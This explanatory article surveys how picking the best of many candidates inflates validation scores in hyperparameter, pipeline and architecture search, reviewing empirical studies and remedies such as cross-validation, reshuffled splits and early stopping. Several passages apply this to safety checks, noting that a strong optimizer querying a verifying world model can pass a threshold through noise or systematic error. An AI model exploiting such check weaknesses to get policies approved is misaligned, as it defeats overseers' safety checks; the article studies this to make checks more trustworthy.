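# Validation-set overfitting by automated hyperparameter and architecture search

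## How choosing the best score inflates it

Validation-set overfitting happens when the way people choose a machine-learning model makes it look better than it is. Someone trains many candidates, scores each one on the same held-back data, and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even when nobody cheats and the data are sound, because each score is slightly noisy and the highest tends to be one that the noise raised. Automated searches make this matter more because a program can try far more candidates than a person can.

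### A search over 250 candidates

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a large study of automated tuning by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, uses the Adult dataset as its main illustration. The dataset holds 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict from facts such as age, schooling and occupation whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Candidate models learned from 1,000 training records. The search scored them on another 500 records, the validation set, and picked a winner. The remaining 47,000 or so records formed the test set. The search never saw the test scores, so they could show how well the winner really did.

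Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, unlike the values a model learns from the training data. Examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and the maximum depth of a decision tree. In this experiment, a candidate was a whole pipeline made up of one of 17 kinds of classifier with its hyperparameters, plus choices about how to fill in missing values, rescale the features and select which features to use. A query is a request for one candidate's score, and the search budget, the number of candidates the search may score, was 250.

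Random search draws each candidate without regard to earlier scores. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the untried candidate that seems most worth scoring next. The same procedure would be architecture search if the candidates were neural networks and the search also varied the number of layers and the connections between them.

After 250 queries of Bayesian optimization, the winning configuration was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on the 500 validation records than on the test set, averaged over 100 repetitions.

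A search can also use a world model as its scorer instead of a set of census records. A world model is a learned or hand-built model that predicts what follows from an action or a policy. The search queries it in the same way, by proposing a policy, reading the predicted outcome and trying another. Some proposals for safe AI would have people use a verifying world model, which is a world model for checking that a policy or plan is safe before it is used. The question is how far to trust a policy that passes this check after a strong automated optimizer has queried the model many times.

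The evidence on validation-set overfitting is mixed. Studies of automated tuning report overfitting that grows with search, while studies of public benchmarks, which human researchers have reused for years, find little. A third body of evidence comes from optimizers run against learned models and simulators. A validation score is off mainly because of sampling error, which comes from scoring a finite number of random cases and shrinks as cases are added. Learned models and simulators can also have systematic error, which scoring more cases with them does not reduce. The arithmetic below covers only sampling error, the milder problem.

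### The optimizer's curse

The basic result comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions, the analyst should expect the recommended alternative to be worth less than its estimate. If three alternatives are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. This average rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

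Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes only a few lines. Call the alternative with the highest estimate the winner, and the alternative with the highest true value the best. Then:

winner's estimate − winner's value ≥ winner's estimate − best's value ≥ best's estimate − best's value

The first step holds because the best alternative has at least as high a true value as the winner. The second holds because the winner has at least as high an estimate as the best alternative. The last difference averages zero because the best alternative was not selected for its estimate. The first difference, which is the disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The proof assumes that each estimate, taken by itself, is unbiased, but it does not require the noise to be normal, equal across alternatives or independent.

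Suppose that, in a search with numbers like those of the Adult search, 250 candidates all have a true accuracy of 87% and their scores on 500 validation cases are independent. The standard error of one score is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 500), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 250 independent normal draws is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score should exceed its true accuracy by about 4 points. A typical candidate gets 435 of the 500 cases right, while the winner gets about 20 more by chance.

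A common approximation for the expected maximum of k draws is √(2 ln k) standard deviations. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a paper on a system that automatically revises the software around a video-understanding model, uses it to model the luck in a leading score. The approximation gives 3.3 for 250 candidates, which is somewhat too high, but it shows the shape of the curve well enough. Inflation rises quickly over the first few candidates and very slowly after that. The actual expected inflation is about 3.2 standard errors for the best of a thousand equal candidates and only about 4.9 for the best of a million. If this kind of luck were the only problem, a vastly larger search budget would not be much more dangerous than a modest one.

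The 4-point figure is still nearly twice the 2.2 points that Schröder and colleagues measured. There are two good reasons to expect a smaller figure from real searches.

One is that real candidates differ in quality. Many pipelines in a broad search are too poor to compete for the lead, so fewer than 250 are effectively competing. Smith and Winkler studied a case with three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced, and their original figures showed the inflation shrinking much too fast as the spacing grew. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced this to an error in their simulation. When neighbouring alternatives lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the winning estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, rather than the 0.22 first printed, even though the analyst picks the truly best alternative 73% of the time.

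The other reason is that the candidates' scores are correlated, because all 250 pipelines are evaluated on the same 500 records. If those records happen to be easy, every score rises together, which has no effect on which pipeline wins. Suppose each pair of scores has correlation ρ. Each score's noise then splits into a part common to all candidates, which averages zero over repeated draws of the validation set, and a private part whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the original. Only the private part contributes to the inflation, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it, from about 4 points to about 2. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a study of tools that automatically rewrite the instructions given to language models, also allows for correlation. It treats the expected maximum of k normal draws as an order-of-magnitude guide and notes that correlated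 proposals may amount to fewer than k independent ones.

A leader with a lucky score is also harder for later candidates to replace. Each new candidate has to beat the leader's recorded score, including the luck, so *VideoHarness-SRSI* models every later comparison with a handicap equal to the leader's expected luck. In the worked example, a new candidate that was truly 3 points better would still score lower, on average, than a leader with 4 points of luck. Scoring the leader again on the same 500 cases would not help, because the luck comes from that particular set of cases.

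### Searches that learn from their scores

So far, the choice of candidates has not depended on any scores, as in random search or a grid of settings fixed in advance. Each individual score is then unbiased, and the inflation comes entirely from the selection effect of picking the highest score at the end.

Bayesian optimization violates that assumption. It chooses its 200th candidate using the previous 199 scores, which reflect the quirks of these particular 500 records as well as what works in general. That candidate's score can therefore be inflated even before the best candidate is selected, and this additional inflation is called adaptive overfitting.

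Schröder and colleagues separated the two effects by averaging the gap between validation and test accuracy over all the candidates proposed at a given step across their 100 repetitions, without selecting any winners. For random search, this average should stay near zero at every step. For Bayesian optimization on Adult, it climbed steadily, and validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy by about 0.8 points on average for candidates from the last steps. The final winner's 2.2-point gap therefore includes some of each effect, so the 4-point calculation seems to overestimate the effect of selection in that search by even more than it first appeared.

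In theory, the worst-case inflation differs greatly between the two kinds of search. For k candidates fixed in advance and scored on n cases, the expected inflation of the winner's score is at most √((ln k) / 2n), however the scores are correlated. This bound is the earlier shortcut, √(2 ln k), multiplied by 1/(2√n), which is the largest standard error that an accuracy on n cases can have and occurs at a true accuracy of 50%.

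For candidates chosen adaptively, the worst-case inflation is on the order of √(k/n). *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives this with a counting argument. An accuracy on n cases can take only n + 1 different values, so a search that follows a definite rule can branch at most n + 1 ways after each query. Its k-th query is therefore one of at most (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates. The tree of possible queries is fixed in advance, so the bound for fixed candidates applies, with the size of the tree in place of k. The logarithm of that size grows in proportion to k, which gives √(k/n) apart from a factor that depends on log n. For yes-or-no prediction, a deliberately constructed series of queries attains this rate, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) explains.

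| | Candidates fixed in advance | Worst adaptive case |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for k queries on n cases | √((ln k) / 2n) | √(k/n) |
| k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, constants aside | about 2 points | about 32 points |
| Queries needed to double that inflation | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to strong optimizers. Under the first rate, overfitting is nearly constant and nobody will ever run enough queries to double it, whereas under the second, four times as many queries will double it.

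Both rates are upper bounds on the inflation. For the Adult search, with 250 queries on 500 cases, the first is about 7 points and the second about 71, which is more than the difference between random guessing and perfect accuracy. The measured gap of 2.2 points was below even the smaller bound. So although Bayesian optimization is adaptive, here it overfit far less than an adaptive search could in principle. A major question for the rest of the evidence is whether this was because the search was weak, because its candidates were too similar, or because it was aimed at finding good pipelines rather than exploiting the validation set.

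### Inflated scores and wrong choices

An inflated score is a different thing from a bad choice, and the literature has not always kept them apart. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give each its own definition. They work with errors, so lower is better. After t queries the search has a current leader, the candidate with the lowest validation error so far. Write val(t) for that leader's validation error and true(t) for its expected error on fresh data. Then:

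meta-overfitting at t = true(t) − val(t)

overtuning at t = true(t) − the lowest of true(1), …, true(t)

Meta-overfitting is the amount by which the leader's score overstates its performance on new data. In work on public benchmarks, Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, use the same term for the difference between a model's error on a much-reused test set and its error on the full population. Overtuning compares the current leader with earlier leaders of the same search, and is zero unless one of them performs better on new data.

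The table lists successive configurations that each had the best validation score so far, and shows how that score can diverge from performance on new data. The first two rows are an example from Schneider and colleagues, and the third is a hypothetical continuation.

| Leader | Validation error | True error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
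| Second | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Switching to the second candidate is correct even though its score is more misleading than the first's, because the true error falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Overtuning begins with the third candidate, which has a lower validation error than the second but a higher true error, 0.37. Schneider and colleagues also express overtuning as a share of the best improvement the search had achieved. Here the search gained 0.05 and then lost 0.02, so the relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 would mean that the search ended with a candidate worse than the one it started with.

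Overtuning requires an error in some leader's score, but even large errors don't always cause it. If every candidate's validation error were too low by the same amount, the ranking would still be perfect. A search that overtunes can also still be the better choice. In a comparison by Schneider and colleagues, one protocol tries a single configuration and ends with a true error of 0.35, while another tries ten, overtunes by 0.02, and ends with a true error of 0.22.

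Comparing the configurations chosen on separate samples of data gives some idea of how often the choice would stay the same on new data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran 240 random searches of 30 candidates each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. In each search they picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. In almost half the searches (116), the winner by test accuracy scored no higher on the test set than the winner by validation accuracy, nearly always because the two were the same configuration. The best test score in a search is still as subject to the optimizer's curse as any other maximum.

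For this reason Schneider and colleagues regard meta-overfitting as a side issue in tuning, where people use validation errors to rank candidates and the absolute value does not matter. That is fair for someone who wants the best available classifier, but the absolute value does matter for a safety check, which usually compares a score with a threshold. Suppose a rule admitted only candidates with an error below 0.25. The second leader in the table would pass with a score of 0.20, although its true error would be 0.35. The search would have chosen correctly among its candidates, but the check would have admitted one it was meant to reject.

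## Evidence from hyperparameter and pipeline tuning

In *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data* (1997), Andrew Ng pointed out that the candidate with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error, and that trying more candidates can make the final choice worse. He proposed estimating the true error of the top scorer among n candidates for various values of n, and using those estimates to pick a candidate somewhat below the top of the ranking. In their review, Schneider and colleagues report that this method beat the usual practice of taking the top scorer on noisy synthetic data, but was too cautious when there was little noise.

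Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, gave the explanation that later work builds on. A validation score is a noisy estimate, and a search that optimizes it hard enough starts to fit the noise. In their synthetic experiments, validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse. Their evidence from real data was more limited. They compared versions of one model and found that a version with a separate tunable scale for each input feature could do better in validation than one with a single scale, but worse on the test set.

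For a long time, the mechanism of validation-set overfitting was clear, but there was little measurement of the effect. Most of the measurements come from two 2025 studies.

### Inflated winners on 64 datasets

Schröder and colleagues ran searches on 64 datasets, including Adult. Of these, 48 were classification datasets, 29 with two classes and 19 with more, and 16 were regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. On each dataset they ran random search and Bayesian optimization 100 times each, with 250 queries per run. They used the same split as Adult for datasets with more than 3,000 records, and split smaller ones into 40% training, 20% validation and 40% test data. Including some side experiments, they trained and scored 6.6 million pipelines.

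The winner of a Bayesian search scored higher in validation than on the test set, by an average of 3.3 percentage points on the two-class datasets and 2.9 points on the datasets with more classes. The median gap was 2.3 points in both groups, so a minority of datasets with large gaps must be pulling the averages up. These are probably the small datasets, since a search on one with 1,000 records had only 200 cases to score on.

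These gaps include both the selection effect and adaptive overfitting. To isolate adaptive overfitting, the study averages the gap over all 100 candidates proposed at a given step, as it did on Adult, without selecting the best one.

Schröder and colleagues then tested whether this average gap rises with the step number on each dataset, using a strict correction for testing many datasets. Under Bayesian optimization, the gap rose significantly on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets, 16 of the 19 datasets with more classes, and only 3 of the 16 regression datasets. The trend was weaker with more than two classes, as theory predicts. The regression result is harder to explain. Fregonara and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that adaptive overfitting might be more severe in regression, but these results suggest the opposite.

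Even a simple optimizer can cause adaptive overfitting. Suppose a pipeline scores highest partly because it happens to get several borderline records right. The optimizer's statistical model receives only one score per query, which doesn't separate luck from quality, so the optimizer proposes similar pipelines next. These make nearly the same predictions on the same 500 records, so their scores benefit from much of the same luck.

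With 100 repetitions to average over, even a small trend can be significant. On Adult, the late proposals were inflated by about 0.8 points, compared with a gap of 2.2 points for the final winner. The calculation for 250 equally good, independent candidates gave about 4 points. A gap of 2.2 points is about one and a half standard errors, which is what one would expect from the best of roughly nine such candidates. If the winner was already inflated by the full 0.8 points before selection, the remaining 1.4 points match the best of three or four. This estimate is rough because the winner may have come from an earlier step. The other queries added little to the gap because their pipelines were either too poor to be selected or too similar to ones the search had already scored.

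### More validation data helps less than it should

Schröder and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a larger validation set, on four two-class datasets, using 100 to 10,000 validation cases and 1,000 training records. On Adult, the winning score from Bayesian search was inflated 1.1 times as much as the winning score from random search with 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times as much with 5,000. The other three datasets gave similar results.

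Going from 100 to 5,000 cases divides the standard error by about seven. If random search's inflation shrinks in the same proportion, the change in the ratio means that inflation under Bayesian optimization shrinks by a factor of only about 2.4. Adding cases therefore makes a scorer safer to optimize against, but it helps less when the searcher uses feedback from the scorer.

Schröder and colleagues interpret the rising ratio as evidence that adaptive overfitting persists in large validation sets. It probably does, but simply selecting the highest-scoring candidate could also raise the ratio. When scores contain little noise, the winner of a random search is usually the best candidate, because few others come close. Bayesian optimization concentrates its candidates near the top, so there are always many near-ties in which noise can determine the winner. Repeating the step-by-step averaging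 at each validation size would show how much adaptive overfitting and selection each contribute to the ratio.

A single score on 5,000 cases also has a standard error of less than half a point, so the inflation may be small even when it is 3.3 times as large. Bayesian optimization outperformed random search despite its more inflated scores.

### How often tuning picks the wrong candidate

On Adult, the search kept finding pipelines with higher validation accuracy long after the test accuracy of its leaders had stopped improving, and it had already tried better pipelines that it did not choose. Schneider and colleagues counted how often a search replaces a good leader with a worse one, which Schröder and colleagues did not do. They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. All the runs in this part of their analysis used random search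 or could be replayed as random search from a grid.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In 70%, the search lost less than a tenth of the best improvement it had made. In about 10%, it ended with a candidate worse than the first one it tried.

Those percentages exclude 38.5% of all runs. Relative overtuning divides the loss by the improvement, which makes no sense when the improvement is close to zero, so Schneider and colleagues dropped every run in which the best leader beat the first candidate by less than 0.001 on the test set. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number among those dropped. Some of the dropped runs were harmless because the settings hardly mattered. In others, the first candidate may have been the best leader, so every later switch was a loss that relative overtuning cannot measure.

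The seven collections differ a great deal. One comes from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). It appears again below because its design lets us compare budgets, optimizers and remedies on the same tasks. The table lists the five collections for which Schneider and colleagues describe the overall level of overtuning.

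| Collection | Candidates per search | What the searches tuned | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | 62,208 | Small neural networks for regression | Almost none |
| LCBench | 2,000 | Small neural networks for classification | Minimal |
| PD1 | 1,300 or more | Deep learning models, including image classifiers | Minimal |
| Nagler and colleagues | 500 | Four kinds of model on two-class tables of 500 to 5,000 records | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
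| TabRepo | 30 to 200 | Many kinds of model on tabular data | In over half of runs, severe in over 15% |

The largest searches overtuned least, so the number of queries is a poor predictor of overtuning by itself. A search can make 62,208 queries and still select a good candidate if its scores are precise enough to rank the candidates. The collections also differ in their data, models and metrics, so the comparison doesn't show that long searches are safe.

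For the effect of budget with other things equal, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches from Nagler and colleagues' collection, each with 500 candidates. The fitted odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 candidates, peak at about 2.4 times their starting value near the 380th, and then ease off slightly. (The fitted curve is a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere, so the slight fall probably means nothing.)

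The odds of overtuning level off in a random search because overtuning can begin or get worse only when a new candidate becomes the leader, meaning it has the best score so far, and this happens less and less often. The k-th candidate has a 1-in-k chance of becoming the leader, so a search of 250 candidates has about six leaders on average, and the next 250 candidates add fewer than one. A search method that keeps finding new leaders would not get this protection.

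Other factors mattered at least as much as budget in the same statistical model. Using 5,000 records instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which builds large ensembles of decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Tuning a flexible model presumably produces more candidates that are close in true quality but make different predictions on individual records, so noise is more likely to determine their ranking.

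### Why the studies seem to disagree about Bayesian optimization

Schröder and colleagues find that Bayesian optimization overfits more than random search, but Schneider and colleagues conclude that it results in less overtuning. Both can be right, because overfitting here refers to how inflated the selected configuration's score is, while overtuning refers to whether the search should have kept an earlier best configuration.

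Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, at 250 queries each. The metric was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The odds of some overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search. When overtuning did occur, its size relative to the gain from tuning was about a quarter smaller with the Bayesian optimizers than with random search.

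Their inflation figures agree in direction with those of Schröder and colleagues. The final score of SMAC3, the optimizer both studies used, was inflated by about 0.4 AUC points more than random search's. HEBO's was inflated by 0.2 points more than random search's, a difference that could be due to chance. These differences are small, but so were the validation sets, which had between 100 and 1,000 cases in a single split. With 100 validation cases on Adult, the two kinds of search produced almost equally inflated scores.

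The smaller overtuning is also partly due to measuring it relative to improvement. An optimizer that finds bigger improvements gets a lower relative figure even if it loses just as much accuracy afterwards. But HEBO also did better in absolute terms, with a test-set gap between its chosen candidate and the best one it had tried that was 0.2 points smaller than for random search. For SMAC3, the difference from random search was too small to distinguish from zero.

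The evidence therefore favours Bayesian optimization for picking a classifier. But it is the more misleading of the two methods when a check compares the winning score with a threshold, and the improvement in the candidates only partly makes up for that.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 searches over settings for fine-tuning language models, which means training already trained models further on a particular task. Each search tried 30 settings, using either random search or a form of Bayesian optimization. Inflation and overtuning both grew as the searches went on, and by the end both were higher under Bayesian optimization. The higher overtuning conflicts with Schneider and colleagues' finding that Bayesian optimization leads to less of it.

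The two measurements aren't quite comparable. Agbaria averaged the absolute loss of accuracy over all searches, including those with no loss, while Schneider and colleagues measured the loss relative to the gain, and only in searches that had a loss. An optimizer that overtunes more often could therefore score worse on the first measure and better on the second. According to the thesis, its data also violate the assumptions of its significance tests, so its evidence of a difference between the optimizers is only suggestive.

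In its clearest result, the winner's score was inflated by 0.2 points on a sentiment task with 8,980 validation cases and by almost 0.9 points on a reading task with 1,257. Given the models' accuracies, the standard error of a single score was roughly 0.3 points on the sentiment task and 1.3 points on the reading task. The inflation was thus about two-thirds of a standard error on both, and the apparent fourfold difference in overfitting mostly reflects how noisy the scores were.

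*Analysing the Overfit of the Auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool* (Fabris and Freitas, 2019) examined a popular program that searches over whole pipelines. According to Schneider and colleagues, this earlier study found inflated validation scores on many of its 17 datasets, especially those with 1,000 records or fewer, but no significant correlation between the inflation and the length of the search, measured in queries.

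That is weak evidence against an effect. Schröder and colleagues point out that Fabris and Freitas ran the program once per dataset, and that it combined several good pipelines into an ensemble at the end, which tends to reduce overfitting. Having one run per dataset is the bigger problem, because the adaptive trend on Adult was 0.8 points over 250 queries, and a single score there has a standard error of 1.5 points. Such a trend could not be detected in one run, and it would be hard to detect even with 17 runs on 17 different datasets.

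### Averaging over more splits

The most dependable remedy is to make each score less noisy. In five-fold cross-validation, the program divides the data into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out one part and scoring the model on it. The candidate's score is the average of the five results, so every record is scored once. Repeated cross-validation runs the same procedure again with new divisions.

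Schneider and colleagues estimated how much this helps in the random searches run by Nagler and colleagues. The figures below compare each scheme with a single split of 80% training data and 20% validation data. Test regret is the gap in test-set performance between the chosen candidate and the best candidate tried. The last two columns pool three metrics, including accuracy, for which 0.01 is one percentage point.

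| Scoring scheme | Model fits per candidate | Odds of overtuning | Change in meta-overfitting | Change in test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five random splits | 5 | 0.77 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.75 | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 25 | 0.62 | −0.028 | −0.007 |

The first five fits provide most of the improvement in the selected configuration. The next twenty improve the accuracy of its score more than the quality of the configuration itself.

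Cross-validation also reduced inflation in Schröder and colleagues' experiments. On Adult, ten-fold cross-validation lowered the winner's gap from 2.2 points to 1.3. If the ten folds together cover the 1,500 records that the single split divided into 1,000 and 500, cross-validation scores three times as many records, which divides the standard error by √3 and would roughly account for the drop. Across the four datasets where they tried cross-validation, the gap still averaged 1.8 points, and adaptive overfitting was significant on all four. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use the same fixed folds both to tune a method and to report its performance.

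All of this reduces sampling error only. If every record carried the same labelling mistake, 25 fits per candidate would not correct it.

### Giving each candidate a different split

An approach that needs less computation is to keep one split per candidate but draw a new one each time, so that the search cannot adapt to the quirks of a single split. Lévesque (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization*, tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, he found that reshuffling the splits improved the chosen classifiers, particularly when each candidate got only one split. Choosing the winner by the optimizer's smoothed prediction of its score, instead of the raw score, could help further. Setting aside separate data for the final choice worsened the results because it left less data for the search.

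Nagler and colleagues worked out when it is worthwhile to reshuffle the validation split for each candidate instead of keeping it fixed. A fixed split tests every candidate on the same records, which seems the fairest way to compare them and makes their scores rise and fall together. With one 20% validation split per candidate, reshuffling cuts the correlation between two candidates' noise to a fifth of its value under a fixed split, because two random validation sets share on average only a fifth of their records.

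Reshuffling the split for each candidate can hurt the search, because a poor candidate far from the best settings can get a favourable split and be selected. It can also help when a fixed split would underrate every candidate near the best settings and lead the search to a worse one. With separate splits, at least one of the good candidates will probably get a fair or overly high score. Nagler and colleagues show that the benefit tends to outweigh the harm when many settings are nearly as good as the best one and the noise is not too strongly correlated to begin with. When the best settings are clearly better than the rest, reshuffling only makes the candidates harder to compare.

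The same analysis explains why reshuffling has almost no effect on five-fold cross-validation, where every record contributes once to every candidate's score however the program draws the folds.

Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffled single splits gave final test performance similar to ordinary five-fold cross-validation, while fitting each candidate once instead of five times. Reshuffling also narrowed the advantage of Bayesian optimization over random search, and they suggest that the choice of optimizer may matter less than whether the splits are reshuffled. However, when there was little data, reshuffling usually made results worse on log loss, a metric that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

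Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed these runs and confirmed that reshuffling helps only in some settings. Over all metrics and scoring schemes, it slightly increased both the odds and the size of overtuning. With a single split and AUC as the metric, it reduced each by about 23% and lowered test regret by 0.6 points.

In that favourable setting, however, reshuffling increased the inflation of the winner's score by an average of 5.5 points of AUC. For a linear model tuned on 500 records, the fitted inflation rose from 8.7 points to 14.2. This is roughly what the formula for correlated scores predicts, because reshuffling turns most of the shared noise into noise specific to each configuration. If the original correlation was 0.75, cutting it to a fifth of that value nearly doubles the inflation.

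A remedy such as reshuffling can therefore help a search choose well but make the winning score less reliable. People tuning a classifier can avoid this problem by scoring the winner again on fresh data. But someone who uses the search's own scores to decide whether a candidate passes a safety threshold would be better off without reshuffling, unless they apply the threshold to a fresh score.

### Stopping the search early

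If longer searches overfit more, the search could simply stop sooner. The difficulty is knowing when. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive a rule from an inequality about how far the chosen candidate can fall short of the best possible one:

true(chosen) − true(best) ≤ 2ε + r

Here ε is the largest difference between any candidate's validation error and its true error, and r is how far the chosen candidate's validation error is above the lowest attainable. The inequality holds because the chosen candidate's true error is at most ε above its validation error, which is r above the lowest validation error. That lowest validation error is no higher than the validation error of the candidate with the lowest true error, which is at most ε above that candidate's true error.

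More searching can only reduce r. Once r is smaller than ε, the noise dominates and there is little left to gain. Neither quantity is known, so the rule estimates both as the search goes along:

1. Score the new candidate by ten-fold cross-validation and average its ten errors.
2. If it becomes the leader, compute the variance of its ten errors and multiply by 0.21. This estimates the variance of the average, with an allowance for the overlap between the ten training sets.
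3. Refit the optimizer's statistical model, which gives a lower and an upper confidence limit on the validation error of every possible setting.
4. Take the lowest upper limit among the candidates already tried, and subtract the lowest lower limit anywhere in the search space. The result is the most that further searching could plausibly gain.
5. Stop if this is smaller than the square root of the variance from step 2. Otherwise, propose another candidate.

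For example, if the leader's ten errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the search would stop once the plausible gain fell below about 1.4 points. Makarova and colleagues run at least 20 queries before they allow the search to stop. They also fit the model in step 3 only to the better half of the candidates, because it then estimates the remaining gain more accurately.

They compared the rule with searches that ran for the full 200 queries on 19 small tabular datasets. The rule saved 32% of the computing time when tuning random forests and 14% when tuning XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees. A cruder rule, which stops after ten queries without a new best result, saved 84% of the time in both cases but raised the test error by a relative 3% and 5%, respectively.

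The more careful rule also raised the average test error, by 0.4% and 0.3%, so the extra queries it skipped would have been slightly useful on average. The increases are negligible given the time saved, but they count against any claim that long searches usually do harm, because stopping early would then have lowered the average test error. It did lower the error in some individual searches, which Makarova and colleagues rightly present as cases of overfitting.

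Schneider and colleagues tried the same rule with HEBO and five-fold cross-validation. It cut the odds of overtuning by about 40% and made the remaining cases about a quarter smaller. But the configurations it selected were worse on the test set than those from the full search nearly as often as they were better, because stopping early misses some good candidates that the search would have found later.

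## Evidence from architecture and algorithm search

The tuning studies adjust models whose basic design is already fixed. Architecture search chooses the design itself, down to the operations a neural network applies to its input, so there are many more candidates. One popular search space holds roughly 10^18 architectures, according to *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020).

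Although the space is large, training every architecture in it separately and scoring each on 25,000 images would inflate the best score by at most 2.9 points on average, according to the bound for candidates fixed in advance.

The way these searches obtain their scores is a bigger problem. Fully training thousands of large networks takes too much compute, so searches score a proxy instead. They train a smaller network, train it for less time, or let many architectures share one set of trained weights. A design can score very well on the proxy but perform poorly as a fully trained, full-size network, so the proxy introduces a systematic error into the scores.

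For each query, some methods compute the gradient of the validation loss (a smooth measure of error) as well as a score. The gradient shows how to change every adjustable part of the design at once to lower the loss.

### Evolution and lucky networks

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by copying the good ones with small random changes. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used this procedure on CIFAR-10:

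1. Train 100 small networks with random architectures and score them on 5,000 validation images.
2. Draw 25 networks at random from the population and take the one with the highest score as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture with one random change, such as a different operation or connection, then train and score the copy.
4. Add the copy to the population and remove the oldest network, however good it is.
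5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has scored 20,000 networks.

Step 4 is the unusual one. The standard method removes the worst network in the sample, so a good one can stay indefinitely.

The argument for discarding old networks is that training is partly random. The same architecture gets a different score each time it is trained, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point in these experiments. Under the standard method, a network that scored well once by luck can remain for the whole search and produce many descendants. The aging method removes it after 100 more networks, so its design survives only if copies of it also train well.

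In small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space, aging gave significantly higher test accuracy in all but one, which used very short runs. Real and colleagues also built a toy problem in which noise is the only difficulty. Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones, scored by its share of zeros plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two methods tied on short strings, and aging did better on long ones. This fits the explanation, because one correct change in a string of 100 digits raises the score by only 0.01, the same as the standard deviation of the noise.

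Still, discarding old networks also makes a search explore more widely, which could account for some of the benefit. Real and colleagues suggest both explanations, but only as speculation. Exact retraining is also rare in their method, since only about 5% of copies are unchanged. A family of similar designs usually survives.

A more serious limitation is that aging only deals with luck in training. The search scores every network on the same 5,000 validation images, so a design that happens to suit those images will score well each time it is retrained. Aging therefore does little about adaptive overfitting to the validation set. It doesn't protect the final choice either, because the algorithm returns the network with the highest score in its whole history, even if it discarded that network long ago. Real and colleagues partly made up for this by enlarging and retraining the top 20 networks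 from each search.

AmoebaNet-A, the best architecture from the searches on CIFAR-10, was also trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, which the search did not use. It reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best human-designed network in the comparison. This result shows that the search found a good design, but it does not measure how much the search's validation scores were inflated.

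### DARTS and the wrong network

Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, replaces the choice between operations with a blend. Where an ordinary network would apply a convolution, a pooling operation or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged), the search network applies all of them and adds up the results. Each operation o has an adjustable number α, and its share of the blend is exp(α_o) divided by the sum of exp(α) over all the operations at that point. The search then goes as follows:

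1. Change the network's ordinary weights slightly to reduce the loss on the training data.
2. Change the α values slightly to reduce the loss on the validation data.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Keep the operations with the largest shares and delete the rest.
5. Build a larger network from the resulting design, train it from scratch and test it.

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS on four reduced search spaces. On CIFAR-10, they extracted the current architecture every five epochs, trained it from scratch and measured its test error. The test error of these architectures eventually rose, even as the search network's validation error kept falling.

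The final designs DARTS produced consisted mostly of skip connections. In one search space, the only alternative to a convolution was an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations. In another space, Zela and colleagues had already trained all 81 possible architectures, and DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it.

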